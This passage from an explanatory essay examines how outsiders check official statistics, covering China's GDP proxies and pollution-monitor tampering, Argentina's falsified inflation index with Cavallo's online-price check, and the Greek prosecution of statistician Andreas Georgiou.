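The index gives too much weight to heavy industry. In 2012, Taniguchi reports, industry used 72.8 percent of China's electricity but produced 38.4 percent of GDP. Freight doesn't correct the imbalance. In a note quoted in MacroBusiness' *Is China rebalancing or just slowing?* (2014), Chen Long and Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal point out that the railways' main cargo is coal, which power stations burn to make electricity. A smelter's closure can therefore lower the index through both electricity use and freight.

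The table shows what happens when services boom while industry shrinks. It assumes that each sector's electricity use grows as fast as its output, that freight follows industry, and that loans follow GDP. Figures are growth rates in percent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (40% of GDP, 73% of electricity) | 6 | −3 |
| Everything else (60% of GDP, 27% of electricity) | 6 | 12 |
| **GDP** | **6** | **6** |
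| Electricity | 6 | 1.1 |
| Rail freight | 6 | −3 |
| Loans | 6 | 6 |
| **Index (40/40/20)** | **6** | **2.2** |

GDP growth hasn't changed, but anyone watching the index would think the economy had slumped.

When industry booms, electricity use overstates growth instead. China's real GDP was 3.69 times as large in 2014 as in 2000, while electricity use was 4.12 times as large. Taniguchi argues that anyone who trusts electricity over GDP must conclude that official figures understated growth over those years. Sceptics tend to quote shorter periods, such as 2014 alone, when electricity use rose 3.8 percent and official GDP 7.4 percent.

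Fast loan growth can mean either a boom or a slump. Derek Scissors, writing for the Heritage Foundation in 2011, pointed out that commercial lending rises when the economy speeds up, but that Beijing also orders banks to lend more when the economy is weak. The index also leaves out bonds and lending outside the banks, and all three of its figures come from Chinese official sources, as *The "Li Keqiang" Index* notes.

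The index can still be useful to someone who mainly cares about heavy industry. CME Group found that it had a correlation of up to 0.55 with copper prices a year later, compared with about 0.25 at best for official GDP.

Electricity use was also better at identifying suspicious provinces than Taniguchi thought. Across 30 provinces, its growth from 2004 to 2013 had almost no correlation with reported GDP growth (0.15). Taniguchi took this as evidence against Li's approach, and noted that several of the places where electricity use lagged furthest behind GDP generated much less power than they used. But it lagged most in Jilin, Heilongjiang, Liaoning and Tianjin. Within three years, officials in the first three had admitted inflating their figures, and a district of Tianjin had cut its GDP figure by a third. The method missed Inner Mongolia, where officials also admitted inflating figures,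 because electricity use there had grown even faster than reported GDP. Electricity use lagged almost as far behind GDP in Shanghai and Beijing, where a shift away from industry is a more likely explanation than fraud.

### Early doubts about national growth

These admissions concerned provinces, but the national figure has been in dispute at least since Rawski (2001), in *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, compared it with energy use. Official GDP grew 24.7 percent from 1997 to 2000, while energy use fell 12.8 percent. Together, these figures imply that energy use per unit of output fell 30 percent in three years. Energy use had risen in all the earlier booms Rawski examined, in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself.

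Rawski based his alternative figure for 1998 on air travel. Airlines were cutting fares by 30 to 40 percent, and their customers were well-off people whose incomes were probably growing faster than average, so air travel should have grown faster than the economy. Domestic passenger miles rose only 2.2 percent, which Rawski took as a generous upper limit on economic growth, compared with the official 7.8 percent. For 1997 to 2001, he suggested total growth of 0.4 to 11.4 percent, compared with the official 34.5 percent, and called his figures "little more than guesses".

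The energy figures turned out to be wrong as well. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Botched Coal Statistics* describes a survey that found small township and village mines had left more than 100 million tonnes of coal unreported in 2000. By 2003, China's own energy statistics showed a fall of only about 6 percent from 1997 to 2000. That is still odd for a fast-growing economy, but much less odd than a fall of 12.8 percent. Rawski had treated the gap between two official series as evidence against the GDP figures, when much of the error was in the coal data.

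Movshuk (2002), in *The Reliability of China's Growth Figures*, reviewed the debate that followed and examined two possible sources of exaggeration: political pressure on local officials and outdated statistical methods. Outdated methods can exaggerate growth without any dishonesty, because an office that underestimates inflation will overstate real growth.

The economist Carsten Holz became the best-known defender of the national figures. Holz (2003) stressed how hard it is to compile statistics while an economy is moving from planning to markets. In 2013 Holz judged the data generally accurate, after tests that included Benford's law found few anomalies. But Holz also concluded that the statistics bureau could falsify GDP in ways outsiders would be unlikely to detect, so these results are only mildly reassuring. Rawski's view seems to have softened. Clark and colleagues list a 2008 study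 by Rawski and Dwight Perkins among those that found Chinese data generally accurate.

Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu tested whether official growth figures were too smooth rather than simply too high. They used Engel curves, which show how the share of spending on food and other necessities falls as households get richer. Suppose families with a real income of 10,000 yuan spend 50 percent of it on food, and families with 11,000 spend 48 percent. If official figures show average real income rising from 10,000 to 11,000 but the average food share falls only to 49 percent, real income probably rose by about 5 percent rather than 10. Their estimates, based on household surveys from 1995 to 2011, suggested that official figures understated growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s. The finding for the 1990s is nearly the opposite of Rawski's conclusion about the late 1990s.

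Freight and electricity data also suggest that China smoothed its GDP figures. Scissors found that growth in rail freight stayed within 4.4 percentage points of GDP growth from 2001 to 2007. The gap widened to 8.4 points in 2009, when freight slowed sharply and official GDP growth barely moved. In 2010 freight grew faster than GDP for the first time in over a decade, as we would expect if the government understated GDP growth that year to make it look stable.

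### Weighting the indicators by night lights

Clark and colleagues kept Li's three indicators but let night lights set the weights. They compared 27 provinces and groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013 and estimated

ln(light) = province effect + year effect + 0.153 ln(electricity) + 0.035 ln(freight) + 0.275 ln(loans)

If errors in the light data are again unrelated to errors in the other figures, an indicator should predict light only to the extent that it follows real activity. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 0.463, gives weights of 33 percent for electricity, 8 percent for freight and 59 percent for loans. With these weights, the index for the economy in the first example is about 9.8, instead of 7.2 or 5.7.

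The weights mattered a lot in late 2015, when newspapers often warned that China's economy was heading for a "hard landing". The table gives estimates of growth over the year to the fourth quarter, in log points, which are slightly lower than ordinary percentages. Each estimate was scaled to official growth from 2005 to 2012.

| Method | Growth |
|---|---|
| Official GDP | 6.6 |
| Li's three indicators, equal weights | 6.3 |
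| The equal-weight index combined with GDP | 5.9 |
| Li's three indicators, weighted by night lights | 8.2 |
| The same three and GDP, weighted by night lights | 7.2 |

Official growth for the third quarter was 6.9 percent, but private forecasters estimated less. Barclays and Capital Economics put it at about 5 percent, and Lombard Street Research put it at 3 percent.

The night-light estimate was high because bank loans were still growing quickly in 2015, even though freight was falling. The estimate's margin of error ran from 7.1 to 9.2, so Clark and colleagues concluded that a collapse was very unlikely and that growth might be higher than reported.

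There are two reasons to doubt the weight on loans. First, electricity produces light directly, so the errors in those two measures may be related after all. Clark and colleagues tried to correct for this, but that made loans even more important. Second, loans pay for a lot of construction, which satellites detect much better than other kinds of growth. Adding each province's agricultural, industrial and service output to the equation didn't change the weight on loans, but this is a rough check because Chinese statistics group construction with industry.

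The strongest objection is that year effects can make loans look like a good guide to national growth when they only show which provinces are growing faster. Clark and colleagues needed year effects because satellite sensors change from year to year, so they could compare provinces only within each year. For example, in a normal year, province A's loans might grow 20 percent and its economy 10 percent, while province B's loans grow 10 percent and its economy 5 percent. A slump follows, and Beijing tells banks to lend more. Loans now grow 30 percent in A and 20 percent in B, while their economies grow 6 percent and 1 percent. In both years, the province with faster loan growth also had faster economic growth. But from the first year to the second, loan growth rose and economic growth fell in both provinces.

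### Trading partners' records

Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2019) made that objection in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* and instead used trading partners' records of their exports to China. Customs officers in the United States, Japan and Europe record these exports independently of Beijing and have no obvious reason to misreport them. The paper also counted exports to Hong Kong, because many goods pass through it on the way to the mainland, and adjusted the total for prices using American export prices.

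The first check was whether imports track GDP at all. Across 165 countries from 1990 to 2014, the correlation between import growth and GDP growth was about 0.79 in the countries with the best statistics and 0.36 in those with the worst. China's was about 0.6. This pattern fits the idea that imports follow the real economy everywhere and bad statistics obscure the link. However, imports miss much of the service sector. In the United States, import growth has a correlation of 0.9 with the output of goods but only 0.5 with services.

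They then took 14 Chinese indicators, including GDP, and removed the long-run trend from each. There are 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 ways to choose one or more of the 14. For each choice they calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the indicators' shared movement. They tested how well it explained imports:

import growth = *c* + β × index + γ × change in exchange rate + error

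The exchange rate is included because a weaker yuan makes imports more expensive even if the economy is doing well. The table shows the typical error, where an error of 1 is roughly what one would get by always guessing average import growth.

| Index | 2000–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP alone | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Bank loans alone | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| Electricity alone | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Li's three indicators | 0.69 | 0.47 |
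| All 14 indicators | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Preferred eight | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The preferred eight indicators are electricity, rail freight, exports, industrial production, retail sales, fixed asset investment, new floor space and consumer sentiment. They exclude loans, even though loans got most of the weight in the night-light version. Adding GDP to the other 13 indicators made the fit slightly worse.

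Fernald and colleagues also found that since 2013 official growth had barely deviated from its slowly falling trend, while imports and the eight-part index fluctuated about as much as before. Groen and Nattinger's *Alternative Indicators for Chinese Economic Activity Using Sparse PLS Regression* (2020), which weights indicators differently, likewise describes the official slowdown as perhaps unrealistically smooth.

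Because Fernald and colleagues removed the trends, their method can't show whether reported growth is too high on average. If a statistics bureau added two percentage points every year, the exaggeration would go undetected. Their results therefore don't conflict with the tax-record estimate that official growth was one or two points too high from 2010 to 2016.

### Choosing weights after seeing the answer

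With enough indicators, some set of weights will fit almost any past data. Fernald and colleagues show this by letting the weight on each of the 14 indicators vary freely. Up to 2015, the typical error with these free weights was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the principal component. On later data the free weights did worse, with an error of 0.57 compared with 0.49, because some of them had matched chance patterns in the earlier data.

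Their own choice of eight indicators has some of the same problem. They ranked the 16,383 combinations by their average error across both periods, so the data from after 2015 influenced the choice and can't cleanly test it. An earlier version of the paper, *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015), found that four indicators matched activity best, including an index of raw materials supply that isn't among the later eight. The choice matters little here, because all 14 indicators together do nearly as well, and a summary in the San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* reports that other combinations gave much the same results.

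The choice of weights mattered in 2015. Equal weights with GDP added gave 5.9 percent growth, while the night-light weights gave 8.2 percent, so analysts could have picked the weights that matched their expectations without falsifying anything. A finance minister choosing among three permitted ways to calculate a deficit has the same freedom. Clark and colleagues limited it by taking their weights from provincial data up to 2013, before the disputed growth rate existed. That prevents an analyst from tuning the weights to get a particular answer, but it doesn't help if night lights are a poor guide to growth. Showing the results for several reasonable weightings, as both groups did, lets readers see how much the estimate depends on the choice.

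### Growth since 2022

The dispute has sharpened since China's property market collapsed in 2021. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimates GDP from its spending components instead of using an index. The table compares the growth estimates in Rhodium's *China's Economy* (2025) with the official rates, in percent.

| Year | Official | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | below 0 |
| 2023 | about 5 | 1.5–2.0 |
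| 2024 | 5.0 | 2.4–2.8 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

The official figure for 2025 comes from *China's Economy in 2025* (Zhou, 2026). If Rhodium is right, China's real GDP in 2025 was about 11 percent smaller than official figures showed. Some Chinese economists have similarly concluded that officials overstated growth by 3 percentage points in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *After the Fall*. For 2026, Rhodium forecasts growth of 1 to 2.5 percent, while the International Monetary Fund forecasts 4.5 percent, according to The Standard.

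Most of the gap is in investment, as it was in the provinces. For 2025, Rhodium credits household consumption and net exports with 1.7 points of growth each, and government consumption with about 0.4. These add up to 3.8 points, which is more than Rhodium's total and implies that falling investment subtracted roughly one point. Officially, investment added 0.9 points in the third quarter, but the statistics bureau's own series on fixed asset investment (spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment) was 8 percent lower than a year earlier. The two series are defined differently, but Rhodium doubts that this explains so large a gap.

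Bank loan growth, which once suggested that official figures understated China's growth, now also supports Rhodium's view that they overstate it. Loans grew only 6.3 percent in the year to November 2025. Rhodium adds that prices had been falling for ten quarters, and that it knows of no economy that grew 5 percent a year through deflation that long.

The investment argument has a weakness, though, because Rhodium itself says past fixed asset investment figures were too high. If officials reported 120 one year when the true figure was 100, then stopped exaggerating and reported 97 the next, reported investment would fall 19 percent but true investment only 3 percent. In December 2025 the People's Daily quoted Xi Jinping telling local officials to stop inflating growth, so some of the fall in reported investment could be a correction of this kind. The official growth rate still looks too high,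 but the evidence doesn't support a range as narrow as Rhodium's half a point.

The trading-partner method can't settle the question. The San Francisco Fed's *China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, which updates the eight-part index, put growth over the four quarters to the end of 2025 at about half a standard deviation below trend. That suggests a mildly weak year, but it is consistent with trend growth of either 5 percent or 3 percent. The bank also warns that trade disputes may have made imports a worse guide since about 2018.

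China's government has mostly responded by defending the economy's strength. The statistics bureau blamed the fall in fixed asset investment on property and weak profits, but according to Rhodium it hasn't explained why GDP doesn't show the same fall. In August 2026 the People's Daily ran two articles on China's resilience under a pen name that investors associate with the country's top economic policymakers. Zhou (2026), in *How China's top economic brass explain away concerns over its H1 economy*, translated both and noted that the message was familiar but the supporting evidence had changed.

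China no longer publishes some of the data that outsiders would need to check its official figures. In August 2023, after youth unemployment reached a record 21.3 percent, the bureau stopped publishing the rate. It resumed in January 2024 with a new measure that left out students and gave a much lower figure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of other series, including some on land sales and foreign investment. Land sales are an early sign of how much developers plan to build, so the missing data makes it harder to check investment, the part of GDP that outsiders doubt most.

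## What governments do to the independent checks

When China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate, outsiders could see that it was missing. Officials have also weakened checks in ways that are harder to notice, by falsifying the proxy, altering what it measures, or punishing the people who publish it. Goodhart's law predicts some of this.

### Falsified electricity figures

Analysts take electricity use from tables of what power companies report rather than from the meters, and an official can change a report with a phone call. The reported figures are therefore easier to fake than the consumption itself, which would require someone to use the power.

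China Economic Review raised an early suspicion about electricity data for 2001. The national statistical yearbook put that year's growth in electricity use at 9.2 percent, but the provinces' own figures implied 7.9 percent. The Review suggested that the NBS had raised the national figure to preempt criticism from foreign economists who cited weak energy demand as evidence against official GDP.

This is weak evidence, because the motive is a guess, and a weak one. Official GDP growth in 2001 was 7.3 percent, so electricity use was growing faster than GDP even by the provinces' count, and the bureau had little to hide. The yearbook also had many inconsistent numbers. For example, Hainan's GDP figures implied growth of 5.3 percent, but its published growth rate was 8.9 percent. A late revision to a few provinces' electricity data could explain a gap of 1.3 points.

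Better evidence comes from June 2012, when Keith Bradsher of The New York Times reported that local officials were forcing power plant managers to hide from Beijing how far demand had fallen. One chief executive said officials told managers to report declines as zero change, according to The Fiscal Times' *China's Economy Down More Than We Thought* (2012). In the version of his report carried by the Taipei Times (2012), an executive with access to grid data said electricity use in Shandong and Jiangsu had dropped more than 10 percent in a year. An economist with ties to the statistics bureau said cities and provinces across the country were reporting flat or slightly rising use.

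Almost all of this comes from anonymous sources, and the bureau said it was "not rooted in evidence". One piece of physical evidence was the coal stockpile at the port of Qinhuangdao, which had reached 9.5 million tonnes, above the record set during the 2008 financial crisis. Coal would pile up if demand for power fell, but also if mines dug too much or dams supplied more of the electricity. The economist with ties to the bureau also said that officials there had begun asking whether some of the electricity data were genuine. This is more persuasive than the coal stocks because the bureau was defending its data in public. Some local officials probably did falsify the figures, but nobody established how many, or by how much.

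A falsified proxy can do more harm than a missing one, because people take comfort from it. In the same report, the fund manager Mark Mobius doubted that China's economy was in real trouble and advised sceptics to "just look at the electricity production".

Derek Scissors, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China Data Fraud Spreads*, predicted that the authorities would falsify electricity data once someone pointed out that they didn't match GDP. If they did, they didn't remove the mismatch, because in 2014 reported electricity use still grew only about half as fast as official GDP. Local officials have also had reasons to push electricity figures down, according to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*. From 2006 to 2010, for instance, provinces had targets for using less energy per unit of GDP.

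### Air that was always just clean enough

The evidence on Chinese air pollution is much stronger. China's central government used pollution readings to check whether city officials were cleaning the air, and until the early 2010s it relied on those same officials to report the readings.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, explain what the officials had to gain. A "blue-sky day" was a day with an air pollution index below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring could earn up to 20 points for air quality in an annual environmental ranking:

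points = 20 × (*p* − 30%) / 55%

Here *p* is the share of blue-sky days, and the score stops rising at 85 percent. Up to that point, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, whether the index that day was 99 or 40. A city could therefore raise its score by reporting 99 instead of 101, but not by making a heavily polluted day slightly cleaner.

Ghanem and Zhang had confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They looked for a sudden drop in the number of days just past the limit. A city that closes factories when the air gets bad will have more days below the limit, but it can't control the weather well enough to remove only the narrow misses. About half of the cities had such a break in their readings for PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across. They found no such break for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day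 counted as blue. Faulty instruments or unusual weather would be unlikely to cause a break only in the pollutant that usually decided it.

The suspicious reports were more common on clear days with little wind. The light wind left the pollution in place, and residents were less likely to notice on a clear day that the official number was wrong. Ghanem and Zhang call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements for most of these cities.

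### What changed when machines did the reporting

Between 2012 and 2014 China automated its pollution-monitoring stations in three waves, and the stations began sending their readings to a national centre. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to test the earlier readings. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a station is automated, and the date differed between cities. They made 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch.

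Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings are right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (1 − 1/1.35). Some of the increase may come from better equipment rather than the end of false reporting, but better equipment alone should raise some readings and lower others. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the old figures had misled people about the risk to their health.

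Once officials could no longer edit the numbers, some tampered with the air that reached the sensors. In early 2016 a group in Xi'an got hold of the key to a monitoring station while it was moving to a new site, and later stuffed cotton yarn into its sampling machines. According to the court's account in InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, the station's PM10 reading fell 41 percent in three hours one evening, while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14 percent. The national centre noticed the low figures in an audit. Two of the men had deleted surveillance footage, but they couldn't change the nearby stations' readings. All five defendants went to prison for 15 to 22 months.

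In Linfen, an industrial city in Shanxi, people tampered with six air-quality monitoring stations more than 100 times in the year from April 2017, according to China Daily. In Shizuishan, further west, someone ran a mist cannon for four days in December 2017 around a station on the roof of the environmental protection bureau. The water ran down the building and froze, and the ice exposed the scheme (Zheng, 2018, *Frozen water offers evidence of deception*).

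Cities could also clean the air near the monitors and leave the rest alone. Using satellite data, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that after monitoring was automated, pollution fell 3.2 percent near the monitors compared with areas farther away. Some cities planned this openly. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025) counts 121 policy documents from 72 cities that list clean-up measures for the areas around monitors. These cities changed where they cleaned the air rather than manipulating the data. The readings are accurate, and people living near a monitor do breathe cleaner air, but the readings no longer represent the whole city.

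American officials have switched off air pollution monitors. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found that a station in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days when the authorities had forecast bad air.

### Hiring the inspector

In 2016 China's environment ministry transferred the operation of about 1,500 stations from city governments to six private firms. The ministry chose and paid the firms, and each firm worked in several distant provinces so that it wouldn't form close ties with any one city. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, argue that the cities formed close ties with the firms anyway by giving them other work.

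Local governments could buy extra monitoring equipment and services from any of the six firms. After the reform, the chance that a city gave a contract to the firm that monitored it in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms, from a base of 12.5 percent. Once a city signed such a contract, the pollution readings from that firm's stations fell, but satellite estimates for the same places didn't. Environmental penalties for factories within 15 kilometres of the stations also fell. By a rough calculation, these contracts undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that signed them.

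The satellite estimates had to be independent of the stations, so Fisman and colleagues rejected a higher-resolution set of pollution maps that drew partly on the stations' readings. This left them with a coarse measure, an average over a 10-kilometre radius around each station. Yang (2026), discussing *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, objects that a city could move polluting activity from the street next to a station to a site seven kilometres away. The station would then correctly record a drop in pollution while the satellite average stayed the same. Yang adds that cities may hire their monitoring firm for local jobs because it already operates there.

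Convenience doesn't explain who signed the contracts, though, because the increase came only from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger and could still be promoted. Moving the pollution is harder to rule out, since ambitious leaders would want to do that too. There is at least one proven case of collusion, in Linfen, where the 16 people detained included staff of the firm that ran the city's stations. The reform probably still helped somewhat because, as Yang points out, cities that once tampered for free now had to pay for it with a real contract.

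Still, China's air did become cleaner. National levels of PM2.5 (the finer particles, which reach deep into the lungs) fell by about 40 percent in the five years after 2013, and satellites recorded a similar decline, according to VoxChina's *China's War on Pollution*. Satellite measurements can confirm a change that large, although they are too imprecise to detect a single blocked sensor.

### Argentina's prices

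Argentina's government attacked the people who published independent checks on its inflation figures. By 2007 it had replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and the new team was leaving out the prices that rose fastest. A low figure spared the government embarrassment and also saved it money, because the payments on many of its bonds rose with the official index.

Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, noticed that supermarkets published their prices online every day. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, describes software that recorded the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket from October 2007 to March 2011. To turn these into an index, Cavallo first averaged the price changes within each category of goods:

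change in category = (product of all *n* price ratios)^(1/*n*)

He then combined the categories using the weights from the official index. Suppose one brand of milk goes up 10 percent and another doesn't change. The price ratios are 1.10 and 1.00, and the square root of their product is 1.049, so milk is up 4.9 percent. If soap is up 2 percent and milk has three times the weight of soap, an index of the two rises 4.2 percent.

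Prices at one supermarket in one city might not represent a whole country's, so Cavallo did the same in four other countries where the official figures had a better reputation. The table gives average annual inflation, in percent, for the same kinds of goods in Argentina and two of those four countries.

| | Online prices | Official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Venezuela | 27.4 | 29.4 |
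| Argentina | 20.1 | 8.4 |

The match was close in Brazil and Colombia too. Argentina was the only country where the method failed to reproduce the official figure, even though it should have worked especially well there, because the statistical office also collected its prices only in Buenos Aires. Cavallo tried a second supermarket, then only goods under price controls, then a basket of 45 basic foods matched to an official one, but the gap remained each time.

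Official inflation rose and fell at the same times as online inflation but was only about a third as high. This suggests the statisticians were scaling down real figures rather than making numbers up. It also means a test for odd patterns over time might have missed the fraud.

The false index distorted other statistics. Recalculating them with online prices raises the poverty rate for early 2011 from 9.9 to 25.9 percent and lowers real GDP growth from about 10 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is rough, since supermarket prices don't cover everything a country produces.

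### Fines, Congress and the courts

Private consultancies in Buenos Aires were publishing their own inflation estimates, mostly two or three times the official rate. In 2011 Guillermo Moreno, the trade secretary who had once demanded the list of surveyed shops, fined several of the consultancies 500,000 pesos each for misleading the public. Opposition members of Congress, who can't be prosecuted for what they say in office, then began announcing an average of the consultancies' estimates every month. Readers couldn't see which firm had supplied which number or what methods the firms had used, so they had to trust the politicians, who had their own reasons to prefer a high figure.

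Moreno couldn't easily fine Cavallo, who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The project's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), published food price indexes from 2007 to 2012, then a full consumer price index until February 2018. The Economist stopped printing Argentina's official inflation rate in 2012 and used the online rate instead.

The government could still have affected the online index by influencing the prices themselves. In February 2013 it persuaded the large supermarkets to freeze prices for two months. A freeze lowers both an online index and an unmanipulated official one, but the supermarkets lose money for as long as it lasts.

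That same month the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for failing to supply accurate data, the first such censure of a member. The censure had little direct force because Argentina wasn't borrowing from the Fund. Still, in early 2014 the government introduced a new price index, which put inflation for January alone at 3.7 percent. The Fund lifted the censure in November 2016, after voters elected a new government that rebuilt the statistical office.

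In its 2005 debt restructuring, Argentina issued securities that paid extra when economic growth passed a threshold. The false price index exaggerated real growth, so it probably increased these payments. In 2014 Argentina changed the base year for its GDP calculations and announced growth of 3.0 percent for 2013, just below the roughly 3.2 percent that would have triggered a payment. Investors sued. In 2023 the High Court in London ruled that Argentina had not made the adjustment the contract required after such a change, and held it liable for about €1.3 billion. Argentina's attempts to appeal had failed by the end of 2024.

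The investors only had to show that the GDP calculation broke a rule Argentina had agreed to in advance, which is much easier than proving that anyone had deliberately falsified it.

### Who held the raw data

The checks that held up best were those whose raw data the government couldn't reach.

| Check | Who held the raw data | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use in China | Power companies under local pressure | Reportedly told managers to hide declines |
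| Air readings before automation | City governments | Reported days just under the limit |
| Automated air monitors | A national centre, with sensors in the cities | Blocked sensors, sprayed water, hired the operators |
| Argentine consultancies | Private firms in Buenos Aires | Fined the firms |
| Online prices | Supermarkets, on public websites | Froze some prices |

The results depended on more than who held the data. Beijing held the automated readings, but local people could get keys to the roofs where the sensors stood. Supermarket websites were better protected because a shop that posts a false low price has to sell at that price. Cavallo recorded thousands of prices from these sites every day, and anyone else could have copied the same pages and caught a mistake.

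A check also lasts longer when its results can be compared with similar measurements elsewhere. Readings from neighbouring stations exposed the fraud in Xi'an, and results from four other countries made it hard to dismiss Cavallo's finding as a flaw in the method.

Turkey's independent inflation group, ENAG, has some of these advantages. Its founders are academics who collect prices largely from the internet, and in October 2022 they put annual inflation at 185 percent, when the official rate was 85.5 percent. But ENAG measures only Turkey, so it can't test its method against official figures that nobody doubts. Its members also live in the country whose statistics they dispute. The national statistical institute filed a criminal complaint against the group in 2021, and in 2022 the government drafted a law that would allow prison sentences for publishing unapproved statistics. ENAG was still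 publishing in 2026, when Cumhuriyet's *ENAG mayıs ayı enflasyon verilerini açıkladı* (2026) reported its figures for May.

Turkey's national inflation rate can also be compared with Istanbul's, but the comparison is weak because prices may simply have risen faster in the city. In July 2026 inflation was 31.75 percent nationally and 35.20 percent in Istanbul, according to Bianet's *Three years into Şimşek's program, Turkey's inflation down only 6.46 points* (2026).

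Foreign governments are harder to punish than academics. The US embassy in Beijing began publishing readings from its own pollution monitor in 2008, and consulates in other cities followed. In 2012 Chinese officials demanded that foreign embassies stop publishing such data, but the US refused. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared the US readings with official ones in five cities, hour by hour, from January 2015 to June 2017. Even after automation, the official stations under-reported pollution more often than chance would explain, mainly when the air was bad. The US readings ended in March 2025, when the State Department stopped sharing air data from its embassies around the world, citing a lack of money.

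## Protecting the body that publishes the figure

Outside checks would matter less if the office that compiles a figure could refuse to change it. Statisticians call this professional independence, and it depends first on who appoints and dismisses the head of the office. A minister who controls the appointment can pick somebody obliging, and one who can dismiss the head at will can get much the same result later. The head alone must also choose the methods, so that a minister can't pick the one that gives the lowest deficit. The head must control release dates too, because a government can hold back a bad figure until after an election without changing the figure itself.

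Auditing, in which an outside body inspects the records behind a figure, is a separate protection from independence, and Greece had neither in 2009. Even an independent statistical service would not have detected that a Greek official had changed an interest adjustment from €495 million to €45 million, because the service received the number already altered. An auditor with access to the debt division's files could have detected the change. But auditors visit occasionally and look at samples, so they can't do much about a minister who pressures the statisticians every month.

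### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In 2010 Greece replaced its statistical service with an independent authority, ELSTAT. Andreas Georgiou, a statistics expert from the International Monetary Fund, became its first president that August. In November he sent Eurostat corrected figures for 2006 to 2009, which put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent of GDP. Eurostat concluded that the new figures were about as reliable as those of other member states and lifted its public warning about Greek data.

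Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in September 2011 and filed charges in 2013, according to Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association. The most serious accusation was that Georgiou had inflated the deficit figure and so forced Greece to seek a bail-out. The Economist's *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing* puts the alleged damages at €171 billion.

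Georgiou could not have caused Greece's first bail-out, because Greece agreed to it in May 2010, three months before he took office. A higher deficit figure could still have led lenders to demand harsher cuts afterwards. But he would deserve blame for that only if the figure was wrong, and Eurostat had checked it.

The second charge, breach of duty, was that Georgiou had sent the figures to Eurostat without letting the board ELSTAT had at the time vote on them. The official who had overseen the earlier figures later brought a slander case against him. Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023) explains that "simple slander" in Greece can consist of true statements that damage someone's reputation.

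| Accusation | What the courts did at first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating the 2009 deficit | Cleared him twice, but Supreme Court prosecutors had both decisions annulled | Cleared him a third time in February 2019 |
| Breach of duty | Acquitted him in 2016, convicted him in a second trial in 2017 | Supreme Court annulled the conviction in 2026 |
| Slander | Ruled against him in 2017 and again on appeal in 2021 | Supreme Court annulled the appeal ruling in May 2023 |

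The American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021) left open whether prosecutors would try again after the third clearance on the deficit charge. They apparently gave up. Wasserstein (2025), the association's executive director, wrote that by then only one of the seven cases against Georgiou and his former colleagues was still open, the one for breach of duty.

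Even the conviction for breach of duty covered only one of three counts. The appeal court found Georgiou guilty of sending the data to Eurostat without informing the board, as Tsiliopoulos reported in *UPD*. It cleared him of failing to convene the board and of holding his IMF post alongside the Greek one for six months. He received a suspended two-year prison sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2018.

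The main issue in the case was who had the authority to decide the figures. The European Statistics Code of Practice gives the heads of statistical offices "the sole responsibility for deciding on statistical methods, standards and procedures", and on what they publish and when. Georgiou argued that a board vote would have broken this rule, while his accusers relied on the board's role in Greek law.

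A board vote is a poor way to settle a statistic, even if it might check a powerful president. A board member who suspects that a railway's losses don't belong in the deficit can ask for the railway's accounts and the rule on classification. Outvoting the president adds no information about either, and it lets anyone who can influence a majority of the board change the number. An auditor who publishes the reasons for disagreeing would handle the same suspicion better.

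In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial because its courts had failed to ask the EU's Court of Justice what the Code meant. The ruling did not decide whether he had broken Greek law. Greece challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July, and its Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the case.

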